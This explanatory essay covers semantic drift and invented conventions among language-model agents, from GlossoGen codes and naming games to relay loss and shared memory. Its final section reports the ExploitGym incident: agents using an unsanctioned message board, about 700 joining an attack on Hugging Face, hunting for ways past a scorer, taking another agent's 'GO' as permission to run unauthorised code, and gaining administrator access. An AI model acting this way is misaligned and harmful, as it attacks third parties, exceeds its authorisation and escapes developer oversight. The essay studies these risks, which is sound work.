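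A fixed reference resists good changes as well as bad ones. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that adding a stronger Kullback–Leibler penalty to training on written examples generally kept a model's behaviour closer to that of the original, whether the change it prevented was harmful or beneficial. Models trained by reinforcement learning with such a penalty remained stable, while those trained on examples without one drifted further as training went on. These results are compatible with Sullivan and Koller's proof that reward training permits unlimited drift and imitation does not, because the proof covers reward training without a penalty and concerns language rather than alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

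The evidence that multitask training protects against drift comes from much smaller networks. The executors that Jacob and colleagues trained had 2.4 million weights, while the models in TeamTR had up to 8 billion. Language models also start with far more English, which could make their words harder to redefine but also gives them many more words and phrases that could shift unnoticed. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests which terms agents still use in the same way, instead of relying on training to preserve their meanings.

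### The price of stable meaning

In the translation game, moderate pressure to keep the English stable did not make the German worse. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 improved the English score by more than 10 points and barely changed the German score, which fell only at α = 5. Both terms that Lee and colleagues added to the reward improved the German as well as the English. English already works well for describing pictures, and the second agent has learned to read it, so a constraint can keep the agents from searching through worse codes.

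The conflict is sharper when a departure from English helps with the task. Executors that misread "swordman" won more games as a result, and a penalty strong enough to prevent the misreading would have removed that advantage. Sullivan and Koller describe a similar conflict in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalizing this made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found that removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning made their results considerably worse, so text that people can't follow may still be useful to the model that wrote it.

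Sullivan and Koller prove that limiting drift also limits reward on every task that meets their assumptions. To earn the most reward, a model has to put all its probability on the most likely correct answer, while human language always leaves some probability for other answers. For any limit on drift, a looser limit therefore allows a higher maximum reward. The proof doesn't establish how much higher, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that on some tasks a model may need very little drift to do well enough.

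One argument that the same reasoning can come to mean something different concerns problems that people usually get wrong. If a model's reasoning stayed close to what people typically write about such a problem, it would usually contain their mistakes, so a model that still reached the right answer would have to mean something else by it. But an unusual solution can still use words in their ordinary senses, as when a mathematician writes a new proof in plain English. A useful limit on drift would have to allow new arguments while preserving what the words mean.

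## New conventions among language-model agents

In the experiments on drift, training changed the agents' weights. Language-model agents can also change how they use words while their weights stay fixed, because each new message depends on a context that grows with every exchange.

Suppose one agent asks another for "a check by someone who has not seen the earlier results" and gets one. Both agents now have the phrase in context, along with evidence that it worked, and language models tend to continue text in the style of what came before. The next request can be shorter because the long version is still in context to explain it. After a dozen more exchanges, the agents may write only "fresh check", and an agent that joins then sees the short form without the explanation.

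A convention of this kind is stored in text, so deleting the context removes it, and copying one agent's notes into another agent's memory passes it on. Two copies of the same model that have worked in different teams may not understand each other's abbreviations, even though their weights are identical.

Abbreviating a frequently needed message soon saves tokens. Suppose the full instruction takes 20 tokens and an abbreviation takes 3, but the sender must first use 25 tokens to explain the abbreviation. Sending the instruction n times takes 20n tokens in full and 25 + 3n with the abbreviation, so the abbreviation saves tokens overall from the second use on. Under a tight deadline, though, an agent may be unable to use 25 extra tokens now to save 17 on each use. Agents avoid this problem if they can agree on abbreviations at a time when token use doesn't matter.

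### GlossoGen

GlossoGen is an open-source platform for running such exchanges repeatedly under controlled conditions. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) used it for a task they call SaveVeyru. The Veyru is an imaginary cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours and has fallen dangerously ill on a visit to Earth. A stranger at its side can observe the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and a doctor who does is available only remotely. The stranger has to report the symptoms and the alien's response to each treatment, the doctor has to send instructions, and the alien deteriorates if they take too long (Schmidt Sciences, *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages*, 2026).

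The agents started in plain English and developed new vocabularies and grammars over repeated rounds. Nobody had told them to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide anything. The news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an instruction that began as a full English sentence and had shrunk to "@D8fB" several rounds later. The other agent understood the shortened version and acted on it. Agents also developed their own language under pressure in Spot the Differences, another GlossoGen game.

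A string of five characters can replace a sentence because the agents only have to tell the possible instructions apart. In a simpler version of the task, a doctor might choose one of 8 organs, one of 8 treatments and one of 4 doses. That makes 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 instructions, or 8 bits, so two characters from an alphabet of 16 are enough to give each instruction its own message. An English sentence with the same content would take several dozen characters. Much of the extra length helps a reader who doesn't know the list of options, and some of it protects against mistakes, since a reader can usually repair a misspelt English word. The two-character code uses every possible pair, so one wrong character produces a different valid instruction.

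Such a code could be a plain list in which each string stands for a whole instruction, like the identifying numbers that Kottur and colleagues' question-answering agents invented. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found more systematic languages that were compositional, so parts of a message contributed their own meanings. The languages were also morphologically productive, so agents could form new words from existing parts, as an English speaker who knows "unlock" and "tag" can form "untag". But they had moved so far from English that people couldn't understand them.

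Three conditions were essential. One was pressure to be efficient. This fits the earlier result of Chaabouni and colleagues, whose small networks used their longest messages for the most common inputs until the researchers penalized length. Another was a "postmortem" stage between rounds, in which agents could discuss the last round and agree on conventions. If talk at that stage doesn't delay the rescue, the token arithmetic may explain why the stage matters so much. Agents could also use it to find out which messages their partner had misread, which the agents in Lewis's game have to infer from success and failure alone.

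The remaining condition was a strong model, since only agents running on the most capable current models developed new languages. Perhaps agents on weaker models fail to propose a usable system or don't keep to the one they propose.

Learning an existing language was much easier than creating one. Agents that joined later could actively learn it just by observing it in use. Weaker models that couldn't have created a language learned one that stronger models had developed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that mixed populations can develop abilities beyond those of their weakest members. A model that uses only English with copies of itself during pre-release testing may therefore still use another code in a mixed population.

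According to Schmidt Sciences, someone who can't read the agents' messages has a harder time detecting cheating or collusion, or finding out how a team arrived at its answer. That person also couldn't take over from an agent halfway through a job, because the earlier messages would make no sense.

SaveVeyru, however, was designed so that longer messages use up limited time, and many working agents have no such time limit. Longer messages still cost money and take up context, so all agents face some pressure to be brief, but the experiments don't establish how much pressure is needed for new conventions to form.

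### Models that receive a request for a new code

Some researchers deliberately ask models to develop shorter languages. *When LLMs Develop Languages* presents a method in which several language models invent compact notations for reasoning through problems. The method keeps the notations that lead to correct answers with fewer generated tokens, whether or not people can read them.

As in joint training for reward, nothing here favours a legible notation over an illegible one that is equally short and accurate. But the notation is text, so it is much easier to inspect, edit or discard than a convention spread across a network's weights.

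*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents develop protocols that differ from ordinary language. It looks separately at how concisely the messages convey what the task requires and how hard they become for outsiders to interpret. A short message can be easy to interpret, like a postcode that anyone can look up, and a long one can be hard, like a legal contract that may be unreadable to most people. A token count alone would therefore be poor evidence of whether a person could still supervise the agents.

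In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef started with artificial languages that had no internal structure, so each message stood for its meaning as a whole. Language models learned these languages and used them in a referential game. In the process, the languages acquired some structure, which let two agents communicate successfully. So language models can make a code more regular by using it, even when the starting point isn't English. The experiment can't easily show where the regularity comes from, because the models had already learned a human language.

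### Naming games

SaveVeyru involves a small team, but in a large population a convention has to spread between agents that may never meet. The standard model of this process is the naming game. The 2006 paper *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* studied a version in which simple agents meet in pairs and have no leader.

Each agent keeps a list of names for the same object. In a meeting, the speaker picks a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer has that name too, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it. For example, if agent 1 uses "wug" and agent 2 uses "dax", agent 2 has both names after agent 1 speaks to it. If agent 3 then says "wug" to agent 2, agent 2 drops "dax". Over many meetings, the population goes through a period of competing names and then settles on one that every agent uses. The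 switch to agreement is sharper in larger populations.

Andrea Baronchelli, who helped develop the model, traces its later history in an essay that reuses the old title, *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026). In 2015, he and Damon Centola paired people to name the same face and rewarded them when their names matched. Each person saw their partner's choice but had no information about the wider group. One name took over when anyone could be paired with anyone, but local names could persist in more restricted networks, much as codes diverged along the chain of groups that Graesser and colleagues trained.

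Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a related experiment in which pairs of language-model agents chose names from a shared list and earned a reward for matching. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters. The populations again developed shared conventions, without any change in the models' weights. They also developed collective biases that the individual agents did not have.

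This sounds paradoxical, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose agents with no history choose A and B equally often, so a test of a single agent finds no preference. After a mismatch, however, an agent that chose B switches to A 30% of the time, while one that chose A switches to B only 20% of the time. If x is the share of agents using A, then each round changes it by

x(1 − x)(0.3 − 0.2).

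A's share starts at 50%, rises by 2.5 percentage points in the first round and passes 95% within 30 rounds. The bias was in how the agents reacted to one another, which a test with an empty memory doesn't measure.

Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority, a group of agents that keeps using a different name whatever happens, could impose its name on a population that had already settled on another. The role of memory in such a takeover is easy to see in a stripped-down model. Suppose every ordinary agent remembers the names its last five partners used and repeats the more common one, while a fraction c of the population always uses a new name. If x is the share of all messages that use the new name, a stable situation requires

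x = c + (1 − c)(10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵).

The last bracket is the probability that at least three of five random partners used the new name. With 10% committed agents, the new name stays at about 11% of messages, because ordinary agents rarely encounter it at least three times in five. Above about 17%, the only solution is x = 1, and all the ordinary agents switch.

The threshold depends on how much the agents remember. If they remember three partners instead of five, it drops to about 11%. If they copy only the last partner, a committed group of any size eventually wins. A longer memory therefore makes an established convention harder to overturn, including one that someone has already corrupted. Unlike these agents, language models may prefer some names to others and can weigh a surprising encounter more heavily than a routine one, so these thresholds aren't predictions for real agents.

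Results from one population size do not necessarily hold for another. Baronchelli reports more recent experiments in which changing the number of interacting agents amplified a bias, created one, or reversed the preference that agents showed individually.

### Emergence World

Agents in a naming game only have to agree on a name. Emergence, a company in New York, placed agents in a simulated world with other things to do and watched how they wrote to each other. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes the company's second such experiment, which ran for 16 days in eight parallel worlds with the same rules and ten agents each. Seven worlds ran on a single model each, and the eighth on a mixture. The agents had access to more than 34 locations, more than 120 tools, real news, and weather synchronised with New York's.

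In several worlds, the share of messages that the researchers couldn't understand rose steeply within the first days.

| World | Messages researchers could not understand |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | Approached 55% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 50% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | More than 40% |
| **DeepSeek v4 Pro** | Reached 20% |
| **Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5** | Below 5% for almost the whole experiment |

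The world that ran on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day.

Some expressions still had a traceable meaning. Agents in the GPT world wrote "clean null" (863 uses) when they had checked for a signal and found none, and they treated that result as evidence in itself. In the Claude world, "name-first" (1,065 uses) meant taking responsibility for a claim by attaching one's own name to it. In the mixed world, "cold read" meant an independent verification that settles a dispute. Agents used it 1,472 times, or about nine times per agent per day. The most popular phrase, "ledger remembers who", was a warning that no action would go unpunished, and agents repeated it nearly 5,000 times.

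Baronchelli adds that agents in one world called independent reviewers "cold hands", where "cold" seems to have a similar sense to the one in "cold read". He also notes that some expressions became patterns for making others. This is a modest version of the productivity in GlossoGen, and it developed without a reward for brevity or an instruction to invent anything.

The researchers could not interpret other phrases, among them "mouthless action-change" and "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". The agents may have understood them, but Baronchelli points out that some messages used technical jargon without a clear referent, so there may have been little to understand. A phrase can also spread because it keeps appearing in the agents' contexts, whether or not it communicates anything. Agents repeated "ledger remembers who" five thousand times, as Facebook's negotiating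 agents repeated "to me", but repetition shows only that they copied the phrase.

The causal tests from earlier research could check translations of agents' phrases. A researcher could take a recorded exchange, replace "cold read" with "independent verification", and compare what the receiver does next. If its actions stay the same, the translation has preserved the part of the meaning that the receiver acted on. The researcher could also delete an opaque phrase or replace it with another. If nothing changes across many trials, the phrase probably carried no meaning for the exchange.

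The differences between models are also weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because each world ran only once. A phrase that catches on by chance on the first day can shape what the agents write afterwards, so a second Gemini world might have stayed readable. The experiment shows that such expressions can arise and spread in an open-ended setting. It would take repeated runs to find out how reliably this happens and whether Mistral's agents really write more plainly than Gemini's.

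Baronchelli disputes the claim in the newspaper's headline that agents invented a language "to shut humans out", objecting that nobody has shown that the agents deliberately hid their conversations or invented an entirely new language. An outsider may fail to follow a conversation between old colleagues who have no wish to exclude anyone.

### Coinages outside small experiments

A larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), which Baronchelli co-wrote, gives a better idea of how often coined names catch on. It tracks names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in a public social network, 40 grid worlds and eight simulated towns. Agents in all three settings coined many names, but most never caught on, so a striking phrase in a transcript usually did not spread.

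Adoption of a name correlated with exposure to it and was highest near the agent that had coined it. This is consistent with agents picking up names by reading them, though neighbours may also adopt a name because they face the same problem and need a word for it. Shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly identified tools and proposals, which agents have to mention repeatedly. In one town, a burst of naming followed an attempt to write outside the simulation.

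The follow-up experiments give the most direct evidence on whether these names are conventions in Lewis's sense. Agents introduced labels for objects with no distinguishing features, so they could not use a description such as "the red one", and any name would have worked as well as any other. Separate populations settled on different labels, and a label lasted in a population because the other agents there used it too.

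On a public network, people may help create the conventions that agents appear to invent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon filled with posts in which agents seemed to discuss religion, their owners and ways of talking among themselves. People set up these agents, write their standing instructions, and can tell them what to post. In some posts, the writers proposed codes that they said were meant to be unreadable to people, but readers cannot tell from the posts alone whether an agent or its owner had the idea.

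The security company Wiz examined Moltbook's database in early 2026 and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. It also found that the site had no way to check whether a post came from an AI agent or a person. If 88 accounts adopt a new word on the same afternoon, the agents may have learned it from each other, or one person may have edited a prompt. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence for what agents do unprompted, but it does show how easily a person could seed a phrase among them, because once one agent posts it, others can pick it up from their contexts.

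Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know every instruction the agents received. Prompts still matter in these experiments, though. People chose to include the pressure for efficiency in SaveVeyru and the stage for discussing conventions.

### A new language or compressed English

Whether these conventions count as a new language depends partly on what an outsider needs to read them. Someone who knows English can expand "indep. check" without help, but needs some familiarity with the conversation to understand "name-first". Nobody could work out "@D8fB" from English alone, though someone with the full record might trace it back through the rounds to the sentence it replaced.

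In that historical sense, even the most opaque GlossoGen messages began as compressed English. This is little help to a monitor that starts reading in round ten, because it hasn't seen how the messages were shortened. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that agents could make new words out of old parts, so compression alone doesn't describe their results well. Some of these words may have no earlier English version for a monitor to recover.

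Their results on learning suggest, by contrast, that outsiders may be able to recover these codes. If a weaker model can learn one of these languages just from seeing it in use, then the messages and their circumstances contain enough information to work out what the words mean. A monitor with the same record might also learn the language, but it would be at a disadvantage because it normally only reads, while a new agent can try out a word and see how its partner responds.

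This could be tested without settling what counts as a language. A researcher could give an outside model half of the record, including what each agent saw and did, and ask it to predict the receiver's actions from the messages in the other half, which should include combinations that never appeared in the first. The model would have recovered the code if it did nearly as well as the real receiver, but success only on familiar messages would mean it had memorised them individually.

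Some of the obscurity may have little to do with conventions between agents. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compares constructions in AI-written conversations with human baselines and paraphrases. Frontier models overuse several that are known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects, and relative clauses that leave out "that", as in "the log the reviewer signed". The sentence about a valve that can't be ghosted has a noun used as a verb, an abstract subject and, presumably, several word sequences that nobody had written before. The study also found notable differences between models.

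Some of the text that Emergence World counted as unreadable may therefore have been the models' ordinary style at its worst. That style alone doesn't explain why the unreadable share rose so quickly in the first days, since the models' weights did not change between day one and day five. But agents copy style as well as vocabulary from their contexts, so ten agents that read each other's dense prose all day could make it denser without agreeing on any new meanings.

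In SaveVeyru, agents developed codes with their own vocabulary and rules for combining it, under conditions that favoured such codes. Agents in Emergence World produced jargon made of English words, used in mostly English sentences, and a good deal of text that may have meant very little.

For drift, the jargon could be the more troublesome of the two. A person who sees "@D8fB" knows at once that a translation is missing. "Cold read" already has an English meaning, usually an actor's reading of a script aloud without preparation. An outsider could take it to mean a hasty first look, when the agents meant the verification that ended an argument. A count of unreadable messages would not include this kind of error, because the reader would have marked the message as understood.

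## Relayed messages and shared memory

In a team of language-model agents, each agent reads a message and writes a new one for the next. This can hide mistakes, just as it can when people relay information. Suppose someone misreads the agents' phrase "cold read" as a hasty first look, and tells a colleague that the agents gave a result only a hasty first look. The colleague never sees the original phrase, so has no way to catch the mistake. Agents also store notes for others to read, and a note can keep influencing other agents after its writer has stopped running.

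### Drift along a chain

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, define drift over a chain of messages by comparing its two ends. Let m₀ be the first message and m_K the last. If φ gives a message's intended meaning and φ̂ gives the last agent's reading, then the chain has drifted when

D(φ(m₀), φ̂(m_K)) > 0,

where D measures how far two meanings differ. By this definition, a message that arrives word for word has still drifted if the last agent misreads it. An error that a later agent corrects does not count.

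In the simplest model of loss, a claim survives each hop with probability 0.95, independently of the other hops. It survives ten hops with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a message that starts with twelve claims ends with about 7.2 of them on average.

If the twelve claims also survive independently of each other, only about one message in 470 keeps them all. But an agent that cuts a paragraph removes every claim in it. In the extreme case, where the claims all survive or disappear together, 60% of messages keep all twelve and the rest keep none, though the average is still 7.2 claims per message.

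The hops may not be independent either, because agents running on the same model tend to keep and drop the same kinds of claim. If they always keep half the claims and keep each of the others with probability 0.9 per hop, the first hop still keeps 95% on average. But after 50 hops about 50% of the claims remain, compared with 8% in the simple model, because the agents have dropped nearly all the claims they sometimes drop and kept all the others.

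Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found a similar pattern in *Lost Before Translation*. They sent a 195-word news story about library renovations through chains of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told each agent to share the important parts with the next. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived to the end. Most of the losses came in the first 20 hops, after which the number stayed roughly level.

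Relaying tended to preserve names and places but remove hedges, quotations and attributions. In the original story, a councilman who had voted against the project said its budget was likely to increase. Without his name and the word "likely", a reader can't tell an opponent's forecast from an established fact. In follow-up experiments, people rated relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, even though they recalled the facts less well. Readers therefore can't judge how much a message has lost by how trustworthy it sounds.

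### From a technical report to an advertisement

Huang and colleagues tested a much shorter chain, in which three agents turned a technical report into an advertisement. An agent playing an engineer read the report and wrote an interpretation. An advertising designer saw only the interpretation and drafted the copy, and a product manager saw only the draft and polished it. None of the agents had instructions to avoid drift.

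The researchers used five reports on different products and ran the chain three times for each. GPT-5 then compared each advertisement with the original report and scored the drift from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant the facts matched, and 4 to 6 meant the advertisement had left out important limits, for example by calling a product "beach-ready" when it was waterproof only in pools. Scores of 7 or 8 meant severe inaccuracies, and 9 or 10 meant invented claims.

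The average scores for the five products were 6.33, 6.33, 7.33, 5.67 and 6.33. Across the 15 advertisements, the researchers counted 61 errors:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Omission | 32 |
| Exaggeration | 24 |
| Misrepresentation | 3 |
| Fabrication | 2 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that drift arose because the later agents couldn't check their work against the report. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because no group of agents had access to the report throughout. Advertisements written by one person also leave out limits and exaggerate, so a single agent writing the copy straight from the report might have scored nearly as badly. Without that comparison, it's unclear from the scores how much of the drift came from the handoffs.

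### Copying and transforming

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) separated the effect of relaying a message from the effect of changing its content. Each test began with a brief containing twelve made-up facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. Six agents in turn had to write out the full brief from the message they received. After each agent's turn, a separate model answered twelve questions using only that agent's message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

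With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the answers were still correct after six hops in all five message formats. If each hop had kept only 95%, the figure would have been about 74%. A small model with 1.5 billion weights did much worse, and its results depended on the format:

| Format used by the small model | Correct after hop 1 | Correct after hop 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact** | 96.2% | 81.7% |
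| **JSON with six fixed headings** | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| **Subject, relation and object on each line** | 81.9% | 61.2% |
| **Free choice of labels, with a value for each** | 76.5% | 62.3% |

The small model lost a fifth of the facts when it converted the brief into JSON, a standard text format for labelled data. Later agents lost few of the rest, perhaps because each fact had a fixed place. If the two best formats, JSON and prose, kept losing facts at their average rates after the first hop, JSON would overtake prose at about the tenth hop. In the fifth format, free prose without the special instruction, accuracy fell by 21.8 percentage points between the first hop and the sixth.

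Zeng also cites a study of delegated tasks in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. The proposed explanation for the difference is that agents in such studies had to transform the content, whereas these agents only had to restate it. Extra work alone had little effect on accuracy. When agents running on the strong model also had to identify the most urgent part of the brief, their messages grew by 24% to 53%, but accuracy changed by less than two points.

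A student project, *A Study on Information Transmission and Transformation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Froemming-Aldanondo, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025), compared two instructions more directly by passing problems through branching networks of GPT-4.1 agents. All 80 problems could still be solved after each agent had to reword the message, but only 38 were answered correctly when each agent had to explain it. Another 39 no longer contained enough information, often because an agent had left out a number. The model was the same for both instructions, so the difference came from the instruction.

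Translation can also change a relayed message. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion often increased when a translation chain used more languages or more models. Stricter prompts reduced the distortion, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choice less random.

Accurate relaying preserves errors as well as facts. Using the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third hop, then compared the rest of the chain with an unaltered copy. The wrong name was still present three hops later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The agents could not correct it because nothing else in the brief identified the right person.

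*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that small errors grow as they pass between agents, as they do in a chaotic system. Zeng found no sign of this. The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts, but none of them depended on it. A wrong deadline could do more harm if the next agent used it to plan ten other tasks.

Drift can also mislead a system about which methods work. Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose*, consider a team in which one agent chooses a statistical method and others write and run the code. If the code uses a different method, the system wrongly credits the result to the method it chose. Their system replaces free text with fixed fields and measures similarity of meaning at certain handoffs. They report that these changes make it learn faster and more reliably. A similarity score is better suited to catching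 a change of method than a change of one digit, because two long messages that differ only in a date are still very similar.

### How shared memory works

An agent on a long job soon has more text than fits in its context, so it needs somewhere to keep the rest. In a typical shared memory, an entry may go through these steps:

1. An agent writes the entry, choosing what to record and how to word it.
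2. When space runs short, a model replaces a group of entries with a summary.
3. When another agent needs information, a search program finds the entries that best match its query and copies them into its context.
4. That agent acts on the entries and may rewrite them in light of what happened.

Each summary or rewrite adds a step to the relay, even when an agent is only revising its own notes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* argues that a model's choice of what to drop doesn't match people's judgments of what is important, but it offers this as a premise, not a measured result.

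Retrieval can fail even when the stored text is correct. The search may miss the relevant entry, or return "use the new supplier" without the next entry, "but only for small orders".

A relayed message usually reaches one reader soon after it is sent, but an entry in shared memory can have hundreds of readers. Some of them read it weeks later and know nothing about the situation in which the agent wrote it.

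### How entries go wrong

An entry in shared memory can become false without any change to its text. Suppose a team records which server holds its data, and the data has a 2% chance of moving on any given day. After 30 days, the entry is still correct with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A search that ranks entries only by similar wording will still place it as high as it did on the first day.

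Two agents can also overwrite each other's changes to shared memory. Suppose the memory shows ten hours of computer time left, and two agents read this at the same moment. One reserves three hours and changes the entry to seven. The other then reserves four and changes it to six. Although each agent subtracted correctly, the memory now shows six hours when only three are left.

When an entry loses its source, other agents can't tell whether it is independent evidence. Suppose an agent has to decide between two equally likely possibilities, and each report it receives is right 80% of the time. If three independent reports agree, they are right with probability

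0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%.

If one report makes a claim 80% likely, two more reports copied from it leave the probability at 80%. Summaries make it easier to mistake the copies for independent reports, because agents may reword the same report in three different ways.

Teams that share a memory may also use one word in two senses. A customer-service agent might mark a case "closed" when the customer stops replying, while a repair agent uses "closed" only when the fault is gone. An agent that counts closed cases as repairs will count too many, even though each entry is true as its writer meant it. Conventions that form within one team, like those in Emergence World, carry the same risk when another team reads the first team's notes.

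Someone can also plant a false entry, which security researchers call memory poisoning. In Zeng's chains, a wrong name usually survived three rewrites, which gives some idea of how long a planted entry might last. Each hop in those chains had only one reader, whereas a shared memory can deliver the same falsehood to every agent that searches for the topic. If one of those agents includes it in a summary, deleting the original entry no longer removes the falsehood, and the summary may carry the name of an agent the others trust.

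### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It intended the agents to work separately, but they found an unsanctioned way to leave messages for one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

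The main message board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. It wrote "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The letters "zz" put messages at the top of the list, "PHASEONE" and the number identified the task, and "no consumer" meant that nothing used the output of the faulty code the agent was supposed to exploit. METR remarks that such messages seem to contain too little context, yet other agents often appeared to understand them immediately. The agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks, which may have supplied the missing context.

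The agents soon had a shorthand for coordinating their work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal and GO to approve one. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the answer to its task by cheating. But in at least one message, "poison" seems to have meant planting altered files, which is closer to the word's usual meaning in computer security. METR doesn't report that anyone confused the two senses, but an outsider searching the board for "poison" would have found both.

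The most consequential entries concerned how OpenAI would score the tasks. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check whether agents had found each answer in the intended way, but the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would. Many agents already had the right answer and could have submitted it, but instead they spent days looking for ways to get past the check they expected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that this work did not improve their scores.

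One message on the board said that an answer obtained by cheating "may fail". Another described the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL", with no hedge or source. The reports don't establish which message came first, so this may not be a case of a hedge being lost in a relay. Still, an agent that read only the second message had no reason to suspect that the claim was a guess about OpenAI's setup.

The agent that sent the second message had also started the board. It was handing its work to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and it posted a file of its findings. The newcomer noted that it didn't need to check a certain piece of code because its predecessor had already inspected it. The newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to the newcomer.

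METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The agents classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. METR didn't check these classifications closely, but if they are roughly right, the mistaken belief about scoring influenced far more participants than instructions did.

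OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its task didn't cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned, "GO authorization arrived!" and continued. Agents had come to use "GO" to coordinate, but this agent took it as permission, which the sender had no authority to give.

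Other agents read the board and refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another told it not to. Factors other than the messages also contributed. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. It also found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to join.

Deleting the messages had not prevented the behaviour from returning. OpenAI had cleared an earlier board on 6 July, and the new one appeared two days later. In its technical report, OpenAI says that some agents had learned during training to leave notes in shared systems, often as external memory. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they could collaborate. Training then reinforced the habit, which remained in the model's weights after the notes were gone. In one of the training runs behind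 the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for relay loss is to let every agent read the original text. Huang and colleagues say that showing each agent all the earlier work could reduce drift but would use many more tokens. Suppose ten agents work in a chain, and the source and each message are 500 tokens long. If each agent reads only the text just before its own, they read 5,000 tokens in total. If each reads the source and every earlier message, the total is 27,500. Giving each agent only the source and the latest message brings the total to 9,500 and may be a reasonable compromise when the source is short.

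Even one return to the source helps. If the sixth agent in a chain of ten starts again from the original text, a claim has to stay intact for only five hops, and its chance of reaching the end rises from 60% to 77%. But the source has to contain the information the agents need. The ExploitGym agents had gone back to the paper, but it had no information on whether OpenAI used the check it described.

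Provenance is a record of where an entry came from. It might include the writer, the time, the source, and whether the writer observed the fact or inferred it. With this record, an agent can recognise when three entries repeat the same report and can treat old entries with more caution. If the record is part of the prose, however, the next summary may omit it, just as the relays that Ghafouri and Ferrara studied dropped attributions. Keeping it in separate fields that a program copies and the model can't rewrite is safer. These fields take up space, and a claim can still be false when its provenance is accurate.

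The name on an entry can also be wrong. On 13 July, an agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. METR found at least 19 agents with such keys and 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature would have shown only that the message came from the holder of a particular key, not that the sender was entitled to give orders.

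Version numbers prevent the error with the computer time. Both agents read version 1, which shows ten hours. The first saves its change as version 2. When the second tries to save, the program rejects the change because it was based on version 1, and the agent has to read the entry again before subtracting its four hours. This repeated work grows when many agents want to change the same entry. Version numbers also can't be used to determine which of two conflicting claims is true.

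Agents can add entries to an append-only log but can't change or delete them, so they correct an entry by adding a new one that refers to it. This preserves the history, which is useful as evidence only if the agents can't gain control of the log. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board but found no successful attempt. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, and OpenAI copied the messages a day later. METR therefore couldn't rule out that agents had altered the record, though it considered this unlikely.

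Searches of such logs can also return old entries along with their corrections, and the logs grow quickly. On the ExploitGym board, the list of top-level entries had reached 14 megabytes by the evening of 9 July, and an agent created a separate mailbox to avoid it. Nobody ever wrote to that mailbox. Another agent set one up about five hours later, apparently without knowing of the first, and the practice gradually spread. A log may also preserve private information that someone has a good reason to delete.

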